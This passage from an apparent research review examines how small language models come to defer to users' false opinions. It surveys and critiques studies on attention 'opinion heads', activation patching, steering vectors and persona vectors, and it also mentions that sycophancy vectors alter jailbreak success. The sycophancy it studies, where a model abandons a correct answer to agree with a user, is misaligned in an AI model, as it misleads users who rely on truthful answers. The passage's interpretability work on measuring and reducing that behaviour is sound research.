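The directions from the agreement grid come from the end of a response, after the model has written the false answer. Researchers can also start with the user's opinion in the prompt and trace it to the position where the model is about to answer. Only attention heads can carry it there. If a few heads do this and little else, the separable part of deference is the path through those heads, and disabling them should restore the answer the model gives when nobody has stated an opinion.

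A direction for deference would control how far the model goes along with a user, whatever the user thinks. A route through a few attention heads would carry the user's particular opinion. Blocking that route could leave the model as inclined to agree as before, but without information about the user's opinion.

### Where in the network the answer changes

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four-option questions from MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, to seven open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They asked each question once by itself and once after a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option. With that sentence in the prompt, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, and individual models ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some of this isn't sycophantic agreement. The researchers included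 questions that a model gets wrong by itself, and three of the seven models (OPT, Pythia and Falcon) are base models, which may just have copied a letter they had recently seen.

To find the layers where the answer changes, the researchers used the logit lens, which feeds the activation at an intermediate layer straight into the model's output stage to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. Up to about layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct option nor the user's had an advantage, with or without the user's opinion in the prompt. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct option pulled ahead if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's option pulled ahead if it did. With the opinion present, the correct option never had a clear lead at any layer, so the model doesn't seem to reach the right answer first and then switch to the user's.

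The researchers also patched activations at the layer where the two versions' predictions differed most, which was layer 32 in Llama. Copying the activation from the run without an opinion into the run with one reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and copying the other way raised it to 47%. They take this as proof that late-layer representations cause sycophancy. But Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers, so an activation at the last one is more or less the finished answer, and swapping it shows little more than swapping the answers would. The logit-lens curves are more informative, and they show the change happening about halfway through the network.

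### Whether it matters who holds the opinion

In further prompts the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the subject. Wang and colleagues report that this changed the sycophancy rate by at most 4.4 points in any model. They also found that Llama's activations for the three levels overlapped, and concluded that models ignore expertise because they don't represent it. The full results, in the extended version by Wang and colleagues, are less tidy. These are the sycophancy rates for three of the models, when the user speaks as "I" and when the prompt attributes the opinion to somebody else:

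| Model and wording | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first person | 48.7% | 47.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, third person | 23.9% | 37.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, first person | 43.0% | 38.5% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, third person | 23.5% | 31.6% | 34.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B, first person | 51.3% | 56.8% | 58.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B, third person | 45.8% | 44.8% | 47.9% |

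Pythia varies by 7 points in the first person, more than the stated maximum. In the third person, Llama and Qwen agree with an expert over 10 points more often than with a beginner, so they must have some representation of expertise. The claim is best supported for users who speak for themselves to a chat model.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found a much larger effect with medical exam questions. Their hints were also in the third person: a line after the options said that someone with a given level of training thought a particular answer was correct. On questions the models could answer unaided, a wrong hint from a board-certified physician cut accuracy to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B, 29% in Qwen3 8B and 34% in Gemma 2 9B. The same hint from a first-year medical student barely changed accuracy.

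Their next experiment bears on whether deference enters through a few attention heads or is a single direction that can be turned up or down. For each question, they subtracted the activation without a hint from the activation with the physician's hint, at the layer where the hinted answer overtakes the correct one. Adding this difference to a run without a hint flipped 63–82% of the answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average difference over all questions did no better than adding a random vector (7% at most).

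Joswin and colleagues conclude that there is no general "trust more" direction. The averaged vector is weak evidence for this, because some hints name A and others D, so averaging removes the information the model needs to pick the hinted letter. In a fairer test, they subtracted the first-year student's activation from the physician's for the same hint, averaged again, and added the result to runs in which the student gives the hint. The prompt in these runs already names an option, so a trust direction could have made the model favor it, but the average still had a negligible effect. However, they tried this only at a layer where the answer had already begun to change, and a trust direction might act at an earlier layer.

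### Steering selected heads

Genadi and colleagues studied how models respond when a user objects without suggesting another answer ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?"). They trained linear probes to distinguish dialogues in which the model gives up a correct answer from those in which it stands firm. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and one on the MLP outputs reached 97.3% around layer 10. They also trained a separate probe for each attention head, and only those for a small group of heads in the middle layers did well.

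The 99.6% is less impressive than it sounds. In the example dialogues, the model that gives in writes "My apologies" and the one that stands firm writes "I understand your doubt, but", so a probe that reads activations from the reply could do very well by recognising an apology. Steering is the better test. The researchers moved activations against the probe's direction in the residual stream, in the MLP outputs or in the most accurate heads, and compared the results with random directions and with a system prompt that told the model to stay truthful. These are the sycophancy rates on TruthfulQA, meaning the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned:

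| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Random direction, MLP | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, selected heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering the selected heads was the only intervention that lowered the rate in both models, although the system prompt also lowered it considerably in Llama. The residual stream had the most accurate probe, but steering there had no effect in Gemma and worked no better than a random direction in Llama. Steering several MLP layers at once sometimes produced gibberish. Steering the heads barely changed the accuracy of first answers, which went from 52.4% to 54.8% in Gemma and from 51.8% to 51.2% in Llama.

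The evidence for the claim is stronger in Llama than in Gemma. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions. If that is the size, Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama went from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is unlikely to be chance. But even in Llama, a random direction in the heads accounts for about a third of the drop.

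The same counts allow a check on specificity that the researchers didn't report: whether steering also stopped the models from correcting their wrong answers.

| | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no steering | 35 of 86 | 19 of 78 |
| Gemma, steered heads | 31 of 90 | 29 of 74 |
| Llama, no steering | 44 of 85 | 20 of 79 |
| Llama, steered heads | 21 of 84 | 18 of 80 |

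Steering seems to have worked in Llama, where it halved the harmful reversals and left the useful ones roughly unchanged. In Gemma, the model mainly corrected more of its own mistakes, so there steering seems to have improved accuracy more than it reduced deference.

Steering helped less on other questions. With the settings that had worked best on TruthfulQA, it lowered the sycophancy rate on MMLU from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the rate fell from 52.4% to 51.5% in Gemma and from 53.4% to 46.7% in Llama. The system prompt worked about as well as steering for Llama on MMLU, with a rate of 58.3%. An appendix repeats the TruthfulQA test with a different split of the questions and a different grader. The heading calls its columns sycophancy rates, but the discussion implies that they are accuracies. If they are, steering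 raised the accuracy of Llama's second answers by only 3.6 points, compared with 12.1 in the main experiment.

Genadi and colleagues also compared what the 32 heads in Gemma with the most accurate probes attended to with what the 32 least accurate did. While the model wrote its second answer, the first group attended mostly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the second spread its attention more evenly over the dialogue. Wei Chen and colleagues had similarly found in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) that the heads with the most influence on sycophantic answers in Llama-2-13B were few and attended strongly to "I don't think that's right".

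This pattern fits the idea that deference enters through a few attention heads, but a head that attends to an apology may just be helping the model continue to defer after it has already done so. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works by making the model attend less to the objection. Steering can't do this directly, because it adds a fixed vector to a head's output and doesn't change where that head attends. It could only change attention in later layers.

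### Comparison with a truthful direction

The method of steering a few attention heads comes from Kenneth Li and colleagues' *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They ranked heads by how well a probe on each could detect truthfulness, then shifted the activations of the top-ranked heads in the "truthful" direction while the model answered. If sycophancy were just a lack of truthfulness, the heads that Genadi and colleagues found should be the same ones, with their directions reversed.

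The sycophancy direction was mostly not the truthful direction reversed. The cosine between the two, averaged over heads in Gemma, was −0.22, where a perfect reversal would give −1. Of the top 32 heads for each property, 32% were the same. The researchers call this limited overlap, but it amounts to about ten shared heads, and two unrelated sets of 32 would share only about four of Gemma-3-4B's 272 heads. The truthful direction also mainly improved Gemma's accuracy, while the sycophancy direction mainly made it give in less.

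This is decent evidence that the two directions differ, but weaker evidence that one of them represents deference. The truthful direction comes from single questions and answers, and the sycophancy direction from dialogues with an objection in the middle, so part of the angle between them may come from the difference in format. The contrast in behaviour also comes from Gemma, where sycophancy fell only slightly and the second answers became 11 points more accurate in the main experiment.

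### Separating the opinion from the answer

A head that matters for sycophancy could be doing either of two jobs. It could carry the user's opinion, or it could deliver whatever answer the model has arrived at. Silencing the second kind of head would reduce sycophancy too, but it would damage every other answer as well. Sixing Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, designed an experiment to tell them apart, with three versions of each question:

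1. The plain prompt has a question and four options. The correct answer is, for example, (D) Helium, and the model chooses it.
2. The deceptive prompt adds a false opinion: "I believe the answer is (B)", where (B) is Hydrogen. The model switches to (B).
3. The label-swapped prompt has no opinion, but the letters B and D have changed places. The model again answers (B), and this time it is right, because (B) is now Helium.

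The second and third prompts change the model's output in the same way for different reasons. A component that matters in both probably helps produce an answer, while one that matters only in the second has to do with the opinion.

The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly on the plain prompt and after every swap of letters and every swap of texts, which rules out most guessing. They also required that at least one false opinion change the model's answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32.8% of the questions that passed the knowledge checks met this last condition.

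Next they patched the residual stream of the last token, one layer at a time, from the plain run into each of the other two. Let $\Delta$ be the score the model gives to its plain answer minus the score it gives to the changed one. The measure of recovery at layer $\ell$ is

$$\bar\Delta(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}},$$

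where the target is the deceptive or label-swapped run. It is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the plain answer.

Overwriting the stream at an early layer, such as layer 5, should have no effect, because later heads can still read the opinion from the user's sentence in the prompt. The patch starts to matter only at a depth where something relevant has already reached the last token. In the label-swapped run, this happened abruptly at layer 17. The logit lens showed the same boundary, with no option ahead until layer 16. But in the deceptive run, recovery began around layer 12. By then the opinion had reached the last token, several layers before any answer did.

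Sixing Chen and colleagues call the first step opinion registration and the second answer retrieval. In Gemma 2 9B, retrieval starts at layer 28. The boundaries for Llama (layer 17) and Gemma (layer 28) match the layers where Joswin and colleagues saw a physician's hint overtake the correct answer, although the two groups used different questions.

The researchers then patched individual heads. From layer 17 on, a head's effect in the deceptive run correlated strongly with its effect in the label-swapped run (0.85), as expected of heads that deliver answers in general. Among earlier heads the correlation was only 0.26, and a few, the opinion heads, had a large effect in the deceptive run alone. When the user had stated an opinion, probes on the opinion heads' output could identify the option the user had named but did poorly at identifying the correct one.

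This avoids much of the problem with the agreement grid. At layers 12 to 16 the model hasn't yet produced an answer, so the signal can't represent the falsehood of something the model has written. The comparison is also between an opinion and no opinion, whereas Pandey's *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), for example, contrasts true opinions with false ones to find the heads shared by sycophancy and lying.

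### Silencing the opinion heads

The deceptive runs included only questions on which the model gave in, so sycophancy started at 100%. Patching in the opinion heads' output from the plain run removed most of it. The researchers also used zero ablation, which is cruder because it also removes everything else a head does.

| Model | Sycophancy after patching | Largest gain from silencing one head | Largest loss on plain prompts |
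|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral 7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

Silencing several heads together removed most of the sycophancy, improving accuracy when the user states a false opinion while slightly lowering plain accuracy. This took only four of Llama's 1,024 heads. The signal is more spread out in the other two models, and Gemma needed 20 heads to get down to 13.1%. The researchers added heads in order of how well each preserved the two accuracies when silenced alone. That order favours this result, so the trade-off may look slightly better than it would on fresh questions.

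The recovery also helps with a disagreement about what happens to the model's knowledge. Joswin and colleagues trained probes on runs without a hint to read the correct letter. On questions where the physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer, these probes were right only about 5% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which they describe as erasure of the correct answer. But a probe trained in that way may have learned only to read the letter the model is about to give. If blocking a few early heads brings the correct answer back, the model still had what it needed to find it. One of Joswin and colleagues' own examples also suggests this, because Gemma correctly reasoned that a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis would have low bicarbonate, then chose the physician's option, in which it is high.

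In all the head experiments the user's opinion was false, so they don't show what happens when the user is right. If opinion heads carry whatever the user believes, silencing them should block true opinions too. That does no harm on questions the model can answer by itself, which are the only ones in the study, but on harder questions it would make the model ignore a user who knows better. The heads may also carry other information from the user that the model needs, and plain exam questions wouldn't reveal that loss. The experiments do separate the user's opinion from the model's factual knowledge well, but they don't distinguish undue deference from reasonable attention to what a user says.

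### Other phrasings, and "Are you sure?"

Sixing Chen and colleagues repeated the search for opinion heads with other kinds of prompts and each time compared the ten strongest heads in Llama with the original ten.

| How the user puts pressure on the model | Shared heads | Correlation of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to an open question | 8 of 10 | 0.85 |
| Rejects the model's first answer and names another | 8 of 10 | 0.73 |
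| Describes the wrong answer without naming it | 8 of 10 | 0.86 |
| Only asks "Are you sure?" | 4 of 10 | 0.27 |

In the third case, the user might describe the answer as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". This description shares no words with "Hydrogen", so the heads can't just be copying a word or a letter.

A further test suggests that opinion heads carry something like a pointer. The researchers took a head's output from one trivia question and pasted it into the model's run on an unrelated one. With an answer-retrieval head, the first question's wrong answer became much more likely in the second run. With an opinion head, the effect was about a fifth as large. An opinion head seems to mostly write "the one the user mentioned", and later heads look up which answer that was. This would also explain why Joswin and colleagues' vectors worked for single questions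 but failed when averaged.

When the user asks only "Are you sure?" and names no answer, the researchers found that different heads affect whether the model gives in. These heads have no such effect when the user names an answer, and several of them strongly encode the model's original, correct answer after the objection. The researchers infer that these heads suppress the correct answer, which leads the model to give another. The evidence is weaker than for the opinion heads. The probes show that the heads contain the correct answer but don't prove that they suppress it, and Gemma gave in to a bare "Are you sure?" on so few questions (12 were usable) that the researchers left it out. Genadi and colleagues used this same kind of objection, so the heads they steered may well belong to a different mechanism from the opinion heads.

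The opinion heads seem to predate training on human feedback. When the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B saw the same wording, seven of their ten strongest early heads were the same. The chat model's ten strongest heads averaged 0.116 on the recovery measure, but the same heads averaged only 0.051 in the base model. Answer-retrieval heads scored almost the same in both models (0.118 and 0.117). Post-training therefore appears to have more than doubled the strength of an existing mechanism while leaving answer retrieval almost unchanged.

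For this comparison, the researchers replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)", because a base model has no fixed notion of a user. The heads also responded to the new wording. They may carry any answer stated in the context, no matter who holds it, in which case the name "opinion heads" is too narrow.

### Persuasive passages and learned head weights

Two other studies reach similar conclusions by different methods. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) put a passage arguing for a wrong option before the answer choices. In four model families, a few attention heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the change in the answer. These "decision heads" copy whichever option they attend to. In Llama 3, the main one is in layer 17. Restoring only its attention pattern to what it was without the passage raised the probability of the correct answer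 by 42.1 percentage points on average. Restoring the head's whole output raised it by 47.3 points.

The decision head's attention depends largely on a single number attached to each option, and earlier heads that read the key words of the passage change that number. So persuasion also travels from early heads to later ones that fetch an answer. The path differs slightly from Sixing Chen and colleagues' because the early heads here write to the options themselves. This works only if the passage comes before the options, since a token receives information only from earlier text. Sun and colleagues also trained a small correction to the decision heads that raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points and preserved at least 95% of the models' decisions on prompts without persuasion. However, the passage contains arguments and not just an opinion, and being swayed by bad evidence isn't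 necessarily deference.

Haoxi Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CauSM*, let training find the heads. They froze Llama-2-7B-Chat and learned a weight for each head, with a penalty whenever a change in the user's stated preference changed how well the model predicted the right answer:

$$\min_W \; L(X) + \gamma\,\bigl|L(X) - L(\bar X)\bigr|.$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error, $X$ is the original prompt, and $\gamma$ is the size of the penalty. $\bar X$ is the same prompt with a different preference, chosen to make the gap as large as possible. On TruthfulQA questions that include a user's opinion, removing the ten heads this procedure selected raised average accuracy from 40.2% to 47.2%. Adjusting heads along a learned direction raised it to 48.1%.

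The gain is modest, but unlike the other tests, this one would penalize a model that had learned to ignore or contradict users. The user endorsed the correct answer in some prompts and rejected it or endorsed a wrong one in others, so such a model would have scored worse where the user was right. Accuracy on the worst type of prompt also rose, from 23.2% to 31.0%. Accuracy fell when Haoxi Li and colleagues removed more than about 32 heads, so only a small number can be removed safely.

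A few components may not always account for sycophancy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, used system prompts to give Gemma 2 three sycophantic personas, one warm, one flattering and one afraid of conflict. For the first two, adding certain directions to a neutral run recovered most of the persona's effect. Removing the same directions from a sycophantic run caused less than 7% of the disruption that came from wiping out the whole layer, so the model evidently had other ways to produce the behaviour. This shows that a component can be enough to produce sycophancy without being needed for it. It doesn't contradict the results on factual questions, because it concerns directions at one layer and personas set by a prompt.

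All the models in these head experiments are small, most between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that larger models concentrate the opinion in so few heads. Nearly all the tasks are factual questions with a short correct answer, and Sun and colleagues tested only multiple choice. This narrow range may matter a good deal if an opinion head works by pointing to an answer, because someone who wants praise for a business plan or a poem hasn't named an option, and it is unclear what the head would point to.

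## The case that steering changes agreement or persona, not deference alone

A vector built from examples of sycophancy may also capture a tendency to agree, or a warm and accommodating manner. If it does, a drop in sycophancy after subtracting the vector would be weak evidence for a separate deference component. Two studies from 2026 make this case. One steered a model towards disagreement and checked whether it still agreed with true statements. The other reduced sycophancy with vectors built for other purposes.

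### Stating both sides of a topic

A model that agrees that books are better than movies may be deferring to the user, or it may consistently favour books. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Matthew Buchan distinguishes the two by having the user state a claim in one conversation and its opposite in another. Llama 3 8B agreed 90% of the time when the user said books were better, but only 16% of the time when the user said movies were, so it favoured books. It deferred on pets, agreeing every time that cats were better than dogs and 95% of the time that dogs were better than cats.

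The test covered 25 topics, with 20 answers to each claim. The prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and give its genuine opinion, then stated the user's view and asked for a yes or no. Buchan called a topic sycophantic if the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Seven topics qualified, and nearly all were matters of taste, such as tea versus coffee. On six other topics, which were well-established facts, the model agreed with the false side less than 6% of the time.

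To build the steering vector, Buchan took activations at layer 8 of 32, just before the reply began. The vector was the average over cases where the model went on to disagree, minus the average over cases where it went on to agree. Adding it should leave agreement with true statements intact if the vector isolated deference, but should reduce agreement with true and false statements equally if it only encoded yes and no.

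Neither happened. Agreement fell by 88.9% on sycophantic items, from a baseline of 93.2%, and by 14.3% on true statements, from a baseline of 95.7%. The 14.3% figure seems to leave out one of the six facts, that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the model affirmed only 55% of the time even without steering. With all six included, the fall was 20%. A test that used only the false version of each fact would have missed this fall, because agreement with the false versions was already close to zero.

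The pattern depends on the direction used to steer the model. On a subset of the items, random directions produced a gap of 7.3 points between the two kinds of agreement, compared with 74.6 for the real vector. But the result comes from a single model. Buchan also tried Mistral 7B, where the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little to usefully test what else it changed.

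Buchan then tried different prompts on three sycophantic topics and three facts, at half the steering strength. The neutral prompt gave the model no role, and the expert prompt asked for an honest expert assessment.

| Prompt | Agreement on sycophantic topics | Agreement with true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93% → 41% | 100% → 97% |
| Neutral | 5% → 0% | 100% → 70% |
| Expert | 2% → 2% | 100% → 93% |

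Under the neutral prompt there was almost no sycophancy to remove, and steering reduced agreement with true statements by 30 points. Buchan suggests that the casual setting partly protects factual agreement. The friendly framing may also push the model towards saying yes to true claims, which would offset some of the steering. The evidence is weak, though, because the 30 points are nine answers out of 30, and one of the three facts could account for nearly all of them.

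### A worked example with two parts

A simple calculation shows how a vector can lower both kinds of agreement, and by such different amounts. Suppose steering can change two numbers in the activation. The agreement part is the model's general lean towards yes or no, and the deference part is the extra push from the user's opinion. A third number, which steering doesn't affect, represents the model's evidence about the claim. The three numbers add up to a score, and $\sigma(\text{score})$ is the probability that the model says yes.

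| Case | Agreement | Deference | Evidence | Score | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model defers on a matter of taste | 2 | 4 | −3 | 3 | 95% |
| Model affirms a true claim | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | almost 100% |
| Model rejects a false claim | −2 | 0 | −6 | −8 | almost 0% |

If the agree set contains the first two cases equally often, its average is (2, 2). The disagree set contains only the last case, so its average is (−2, 0). The agree average minus the disagree average is (4, 2), and subtracting this difference lowers every score by 6.

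Leaving genuine agreement out of the agree set wouldn't solve this, because the difference would be (2, 4) − (−2, 0) = (4, 4), which still contains the whole agreement part. That part cancels only if the model agrees in both sets. Sycophantic agreement minus genuine agreement is (2, 4) − (2, 0) = (0, 4), which contains only deference.

| Intervention | Score on the matter of taste | Score on the true claim |
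|---|---|---|
| None | 3 (95%) | 8 (almost 100%) |
| Subtract (4, 2) | −3 (5%) | 2 (88%) |
| Subtract (0, 4) | −1 (27%) | 4 (98%) |
| Project out (0, 4) | −1 (27%) | 8 (almost 100%) |

Subtracting even the pure deference vector lowers the true claim's score, because steering adds the same vector whether or not there is any deference to remove. Projecting the direction out avoids this, since it removes deference only where it is present. In a real model, subtraction could also affect only deference if negative amounts of it had no effect on later layers. A deference vector built from real contrast sets would also partly encode falsehood, as in the agreement grid.

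Subtracting (4, 2) pushes both cases equally hard, yet agreement collapses on the matter of taste and barely drops on the true claim, much like Buchan's result. Buchan rules out a uniform push because both groups started from similar rates of agreement. But 20 answers can't distinguish a score of 5 from a score of 10, since both would probably produce 20 yeses. The true statements may have started with much higher scores, which could fall much further before the answers changed.

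Buchan's figures for individual facts suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Before steering, the model affirmed that vaccines do not cause autism 83% of the time and that humans cause climate change 95% of the time, so its margins there were small. A uniform push strong enough to take the sycophantic items from 93% to about 10% would have taken these two facts to about 4% and 14%. But the five facts averaged about 82% under steering, so these two must have averaged at least about 55%, even if the other three stayed at 100%. With so few answers per claim this is only suggestive, but steering seems to have lowered agreement with the facts less than a uniform push would have.

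The size of the effect was also predictable from the lower of the model's two agreement rates on each topic, which Buchan used as a measure of sycophancy. This rate correlated strongly with the fall in agreement under steering (0.88 over the original topics and 0.84 over 12 new ones). The exception was one of the new topics, the ethics of zoos. The model agreed 73% of the time that zoos are unethical and 87% of the time that they are ethical, which predicted a fall of 72%, but agreement fell by only 24%. Buchan notes that the measure may reflect how shallow the model's agreement is, which needn't be a matter of deference.

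The vector may capture more than agreement. Buchan cites work in which steering vectors for sycophancy and other seemingly harmless traits changed the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. A vector for disagreement might therefore overlap with the direction that makes a model refuse requests, though Buchan didn't test this.

### Balanced examples and where to add the vector

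Better contrast sets may not be enough. Yang and colleagues balanced the letters A and B in theirs. Where A always stands for "Agree" and B for "Disagree", this also balances the two words, so neither should remain in the average.

Strong steering still produced a push towards "Agree". In SmolLM3, adding the vector multiplied the odds of A ("Agree") over B by about 34 on average. Swapping the order of the options reversed the push but also weakened it, so the push mainly followed the word "Agree" and partly the letter A.

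Nearly all of this effect came from adding the vector to the prompt tokens. When Yang and colleagues added it only to the assistant's turn, sycophancy changed slightly in the expected direction in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, but not in OLMo 3. A vector's effect therefore depends on where researchers add it, as well as on the examples used to build it. Perhaps steering the prompt changes how the model processes the question, before it computes whether to defer.

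*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that vectors from contrastive activation addition (CAA) steer more reliably when the two sets of activations separate cleanly. Measuring this separation is a useful check on whether a vector will steer the model, but it can't establish what the vector represents. For example, activations for yes and no answers could separate very cleanly, but the resulting vector would still represent deference poorly.

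### What can be read and what can be changed

Buchan also asked whether Llama represents sycophantic agreement differently from agreement with true statements. For each kind, Buchan found the ten directions along which the activations at layer 8 varied most, then measured how much the two sets of directions overlapped. On a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical), the overlap was 0.15, compared with an average of 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. The two kinds of agreement therefore occupied distinct subspaces.

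The sycophantic and factual subspaces captured similar shares of the steering vector, 31% and 33%, and their ratio stayed between 0.90 and 0.97 when Buchan used more or fewer directions. Buchan concludes that the distinction can be read from the activations but not controlled by changing them, at least with this vector at this place in the network.

The subspaces are weaker evidence than they look, because the two groups of activations also differ in subject. One group comes mostly from conversations about pets, drinks and seasons, and the other from those about the Earth, vaccines and the moon landing. Random splits mix these subjects, so they can't be used to measure how much of the separation is due to topic. The equal projection isn't very puzzling either. In the worked example, one vector affects both cases equally, and the visible results differ only because the evidence differs.

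In other areas too, information that can be read from a model's activations often can't be used to change its behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that successful readout doesn't imply control over behaviour. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that medical errors were readable from a model's activations, but adding a fixed vector didn't correct them. Erasing the information made the model's performance 3.6 points worse, so it seems to have been entangled with the computation the model needed for the task.

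Genadi and colleagues found a similar gap for sycophancy. Their most accurate probe, on the residual stream, was of little use for steering.

Steering can also work where reading fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested vectors that make a model carry out a task, across 12 tasks and six models. Steering often produced the correct output even when the logit lens couldn't find that output at any layer. The reverse, where the logit lens found an answer that steering couldn't produce, occurred in only 3 of 72 cases. Whether a distinction can be read therefore doesn't prove whether steering can affect it.

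### Vectors for doubtful personas

Kelkar and colleagues steered with vectors for general roles, such as Skeptic and Judge, rather than vectors built for sycophancy. The role vectors came from a library that Lu and colleagues had released earlier in 2026. Each vector is the difference between the model's average activation when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual assistant. Kelkar and colleagues used sycophancy questions only to choose how strongly to steer.

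They tested Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on 300 philosophy questions in which the user states a view and the model picks one of two options. Their main measure was the log-probability of the user's option minus that of the other option. They also counted how often each model preferred the user's option. Before steering, Gemma did so 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%. The random vectors below have the same strength as the role vectors.

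| Vector | Gemma, log-probability gap | Gemma, share siding with user | Qwen, log-probability gap | Qwen, share siding with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

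On the log-probability measure, the vectors for the three doubting roles produced on average 68% of CAA's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Measured by the share of answers siding with the user, they produced about 103% in Gemma and 62% in Qwen, where the Judge vector changed few actual choices. On both measures, vectors for scepticism produced much of the effect of a vector built for sycophancy.

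In Qwen, it is less clear how much of this effect is due to scepticism, because random vectors also had an effect. The effects of the doubting roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma.

The Gemma result has a different weakness. Steering lowered the share of answers siding with the user to about 50%, the score of a model that ignores the user's opinion. But Gemma chose option A 93% of the time, and a model that always chose A would also score 50%, because every question appeared with its options in both orders.

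Kelkar and colleagues said in an early abstract that the role vectors, unlike CAA, kept the model accurate when the user was right, but they withdrew this claim in the revised paper. They had originally scored the model's responses to 16 factual claims by looking for keywords, which gave CAA 9, Skeptic 13 and Judge 14. This method marked CAA down even where the model explicitly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4. When an AI reviewer regraded the answers by whether they contained the correct fact, CAA, Skeptic, Judge and the unsteered model all scored 16. Devil's Advocate scored 13, with three answers unresolved.

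The regrading is also limited because the reviewer could see which vector had produced each answer, and most of the saved answers stopped at 500 characters. The test was too small to detect a loss like the 14% that Buchan found. But these results give no evidence that CAA is worse than a persona vector at preserving agreement with the truth.

### Whether sycophancy belongs to the persona

According to the same early abstract, sycophancy is better understood as a property of the model's persona than as a single steerable direction. If so, a sceptical persona should defer less and an agreeable one more. But steering Gemma towards agreeable roles barely changed the log-probability gap, which moved by −0.05 for Peacekeeper, +0.10 for Pacifist and +0.05 for Collaborator.

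The Qwen results can't settle whether steering towards agreeable roles increases sycophancy. The model already sided with the user 84% of the time, which left little room for an increase, and strong steering towards Pacifist made it repeat itself endlessly. For each of the other two agreeable roles, the tuning procedure selected steering away from the role, so the experiment didn't properly test steering towards it.

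The evidence for the asymmetry therefore comes mainly from Gemma. The asymmetry may arise because the ordinary assistant is already about as accommodating as these roles, or because a peacekeeper avoids taking sides rather than agreeing with the user. Neither explanation rules out a persona account, but the simple version doesn't fit the results well, since it would have sycophancy rise and fall with how agreeable the role is.

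Two roles that Kelkar and colleagues left out of the main comparison fit the persona explanation even less. Scientist and Contrarian lowered sycophancy in Gemma when the researchers steered towards the role, and in Qwen when they steered away from it. A contrarian persona could explain the drop in Gemma, but it is hard to see why moving away from that persona would also lower sycophancy in Qwen. The role names are also a poor guide to how the vectors relate. In Gemma, the Judge vector was closer to Peacekeeper, with a cosine of 0.65, than to either of the other doubting roles, yet Judge clearly lowered sycophancy and Peacekeeper hardly changed it.

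We can't answer the question from the geometry either. The role vectors were nearly at right angles to the CAA vector, with absolute cosines below 0.17. In Gemma, any overlap between the doubting roles and CAA was slightly towards the sycophantic side, so it probably doesn't explain why those roles worked. But vectors at right angles can still act on the same decision. In the worked example, subtracting either (6, 0) or (0, 6) lowers every score by 6, although the two vectors are at right angles. Kelkar and colleagues accept this in the revised paper, which claims only that the interventions are geometrically different.

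Buchan's prompts give better support for a persona account. The model agreed on the sycophantic topics 93% of the time when it played a friend and 2% when it played an expert. Role wasn't the only difference, since only the friend prompt put the opinion in the first person ("I think"). But the expert prompt also attributed the claim to a user, so agreement can't have fallen to 2% just because nobody was said to hold the opinion.

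Jain and colleagues offer some evidence that different motives for agreeing correspond to different activations in the model. Their warm, flattering and conflict-avoiding personas produced similar text, and a judge that saw only the text picked the right persona 57.8% of the time. Probes on Gemma 2's activations identified the persona every time from layer 14 onwards. Their accuracy is unsurprising because each persona had its own system prompt, which a probe could learn to detect.

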